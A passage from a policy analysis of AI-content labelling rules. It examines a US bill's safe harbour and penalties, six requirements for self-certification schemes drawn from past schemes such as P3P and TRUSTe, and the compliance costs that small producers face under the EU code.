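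Under the bill's *safe harbour*, the FTC could set technical standards, and any provider or platform that followed them would count as complying with the labelling duties. This would spare honest companies from guessing what a court might consider adequate. But a company could follow the standards and still produce marks that are easy to remove, and the bill provides for no audits to check compliance. A working group would have about 15 months after the law passed to write the standards.

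The bill is stronger on lying. It would ban knowingly adding false information about a file's origin in order to deceive. It would also ban knowingly distributing, for financial benefit, AI content without the required label or genuine content with one. Tools made for these purposes would be banned too. The government could claim up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or up to $25,000 for each violation, and courts could triple the damages for a repeat offence within three years. If an illustrator strips the label from a realistic picture to protect a $200 commission, a 0.8 percent chance of paying $25,000 would offset the gain, as would an 8 percent chance of paying $2,500.

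The words "for financial benefit" leave a gap in the ban on distribution. A harasser who posts an unlabelled deepfake for no money, and adds no false information to it, seems to escape the ban. The person shown could not sue under the bill either, since only federal and state authorities, and AI providers and platforms harmed by the violation, can do so.

### Six requirements

The earlier schemes suggest what a self-certification scheme for AI content would need:

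- **Verified identity.** Habeas could sue Carson but not the pharmacy spammer it couldn't identify. A signature on a file is harder to copy than a poem, but it helps only if somebody has checked who holds the signing key, as C2PA's trust list is meant to ensure.
- **A precise definition of what counts as AI-generated.** Some P3P sites declared that they collected no identifying data and also that they collected email addresses, perhaps because they didn't think an address was identifying. AI rules leave similar room for confusion. DLA Piper (2026) explains that under the EU rules on realistic content, an image that defies the laws of physics needs no label, because the test is whether a reasonable viewer might think it could exist. The US bill also asks whether AI materially changed the meaning. Producers would need worked examples to apply either test consistently, and the bill would have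 its working group supply some.
- **Random audits.** TRUSTe waited for complaints and then dismissed them. Suppose regulators instead tested 10 of the code's 95 providers each year, chosen at random. If leaving out the marks saved a company €100,000 a year and a test always revealed it, a fine above €950,000 would remove the incentive.
- **Withdrawal of status.** Fines alone may not deter small companies, whose maximum under the AI Act is 3 percent of turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 million that is €60,000, less than the €100,000 it would save in the same example, even if regulators tested it every year. Losing its place on an official list or in an app store could cost it more, but only if this happens more often than TRUSTe's two revocations in ten years. The Commission's signing instructions explain how a company can withdraw its own signature, but not how the Commission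 would remove a company that broke its promises.
- **Penalties for false claims in both directions.** No regulator penalised false P3P policies, so sites risked nothing by copying one. A law that punishes only missing labels would similarly let someone attach an AI label to a genuine recording of a bribe.
- **A benefit that depends on honesty.** Internet Explorer accepted cookies in return for almost any string of letters, and influencers gained little or nothing from disclosure. A social network could approve political advertisements faster for agencies whose declarations had passed random checks, and stop doing so after a false one.

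### The cost to small producers

These requirements would favour large companies, because many of the costs don't shrink with the size of the business. If certificates, testing and record-keeping cost €50,000 a year, they would take 5 percent of the revenue of a company that earns €1 million, but a negligible share of Google's. For some small, honest companies, *C* would then exceed *B*. They would stay out of the scheme, and customers might take their absence as a bad sign. Large companies object too. PPC Land reported that Meta, while signing the code, warned against "additional regulatory complexity for providers".

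The EU code makes several concessions to small firms. They can keep simpler compliance records, and any company can use the watermark and test results of the provider whose model it builds on. A company with fewer than a million monthly users may charge very heavy users of an expensive detector, except regulators, journalists and researchers. About half of the signatories are small, new companies, which suggests the process doesn't keep them out. But signing costs very little, so their signatures don't show that they can afford marks that work.

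Regulators could also pay for the audits. The test orders described earlier would cost a provider almost nothing. BBBOnLine had to evaluate each applicant in detail and issued only a few hundred seals, whereas Leon and colleagues' software checked more than 33,000 websites. Software would still miss declarations that are well formed but false, like the policy that sites copied from the technology blog, so inspectors would have to check a smaller sample by hand.

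Reducing the paperwork for small companies, while keeping the same marks and the same ban on false claims, would be better than exempting them. An exemption would be cheaper, but it would cover the group that most needs checking, because most of the small image generators in the 2025 survey had no machine-readable mark. It would also give a dishonest operator a reason to split one business into several. Individual creators could get the basic tools free, as they did from Habeas, and businesses that profit from the status could pay for them.
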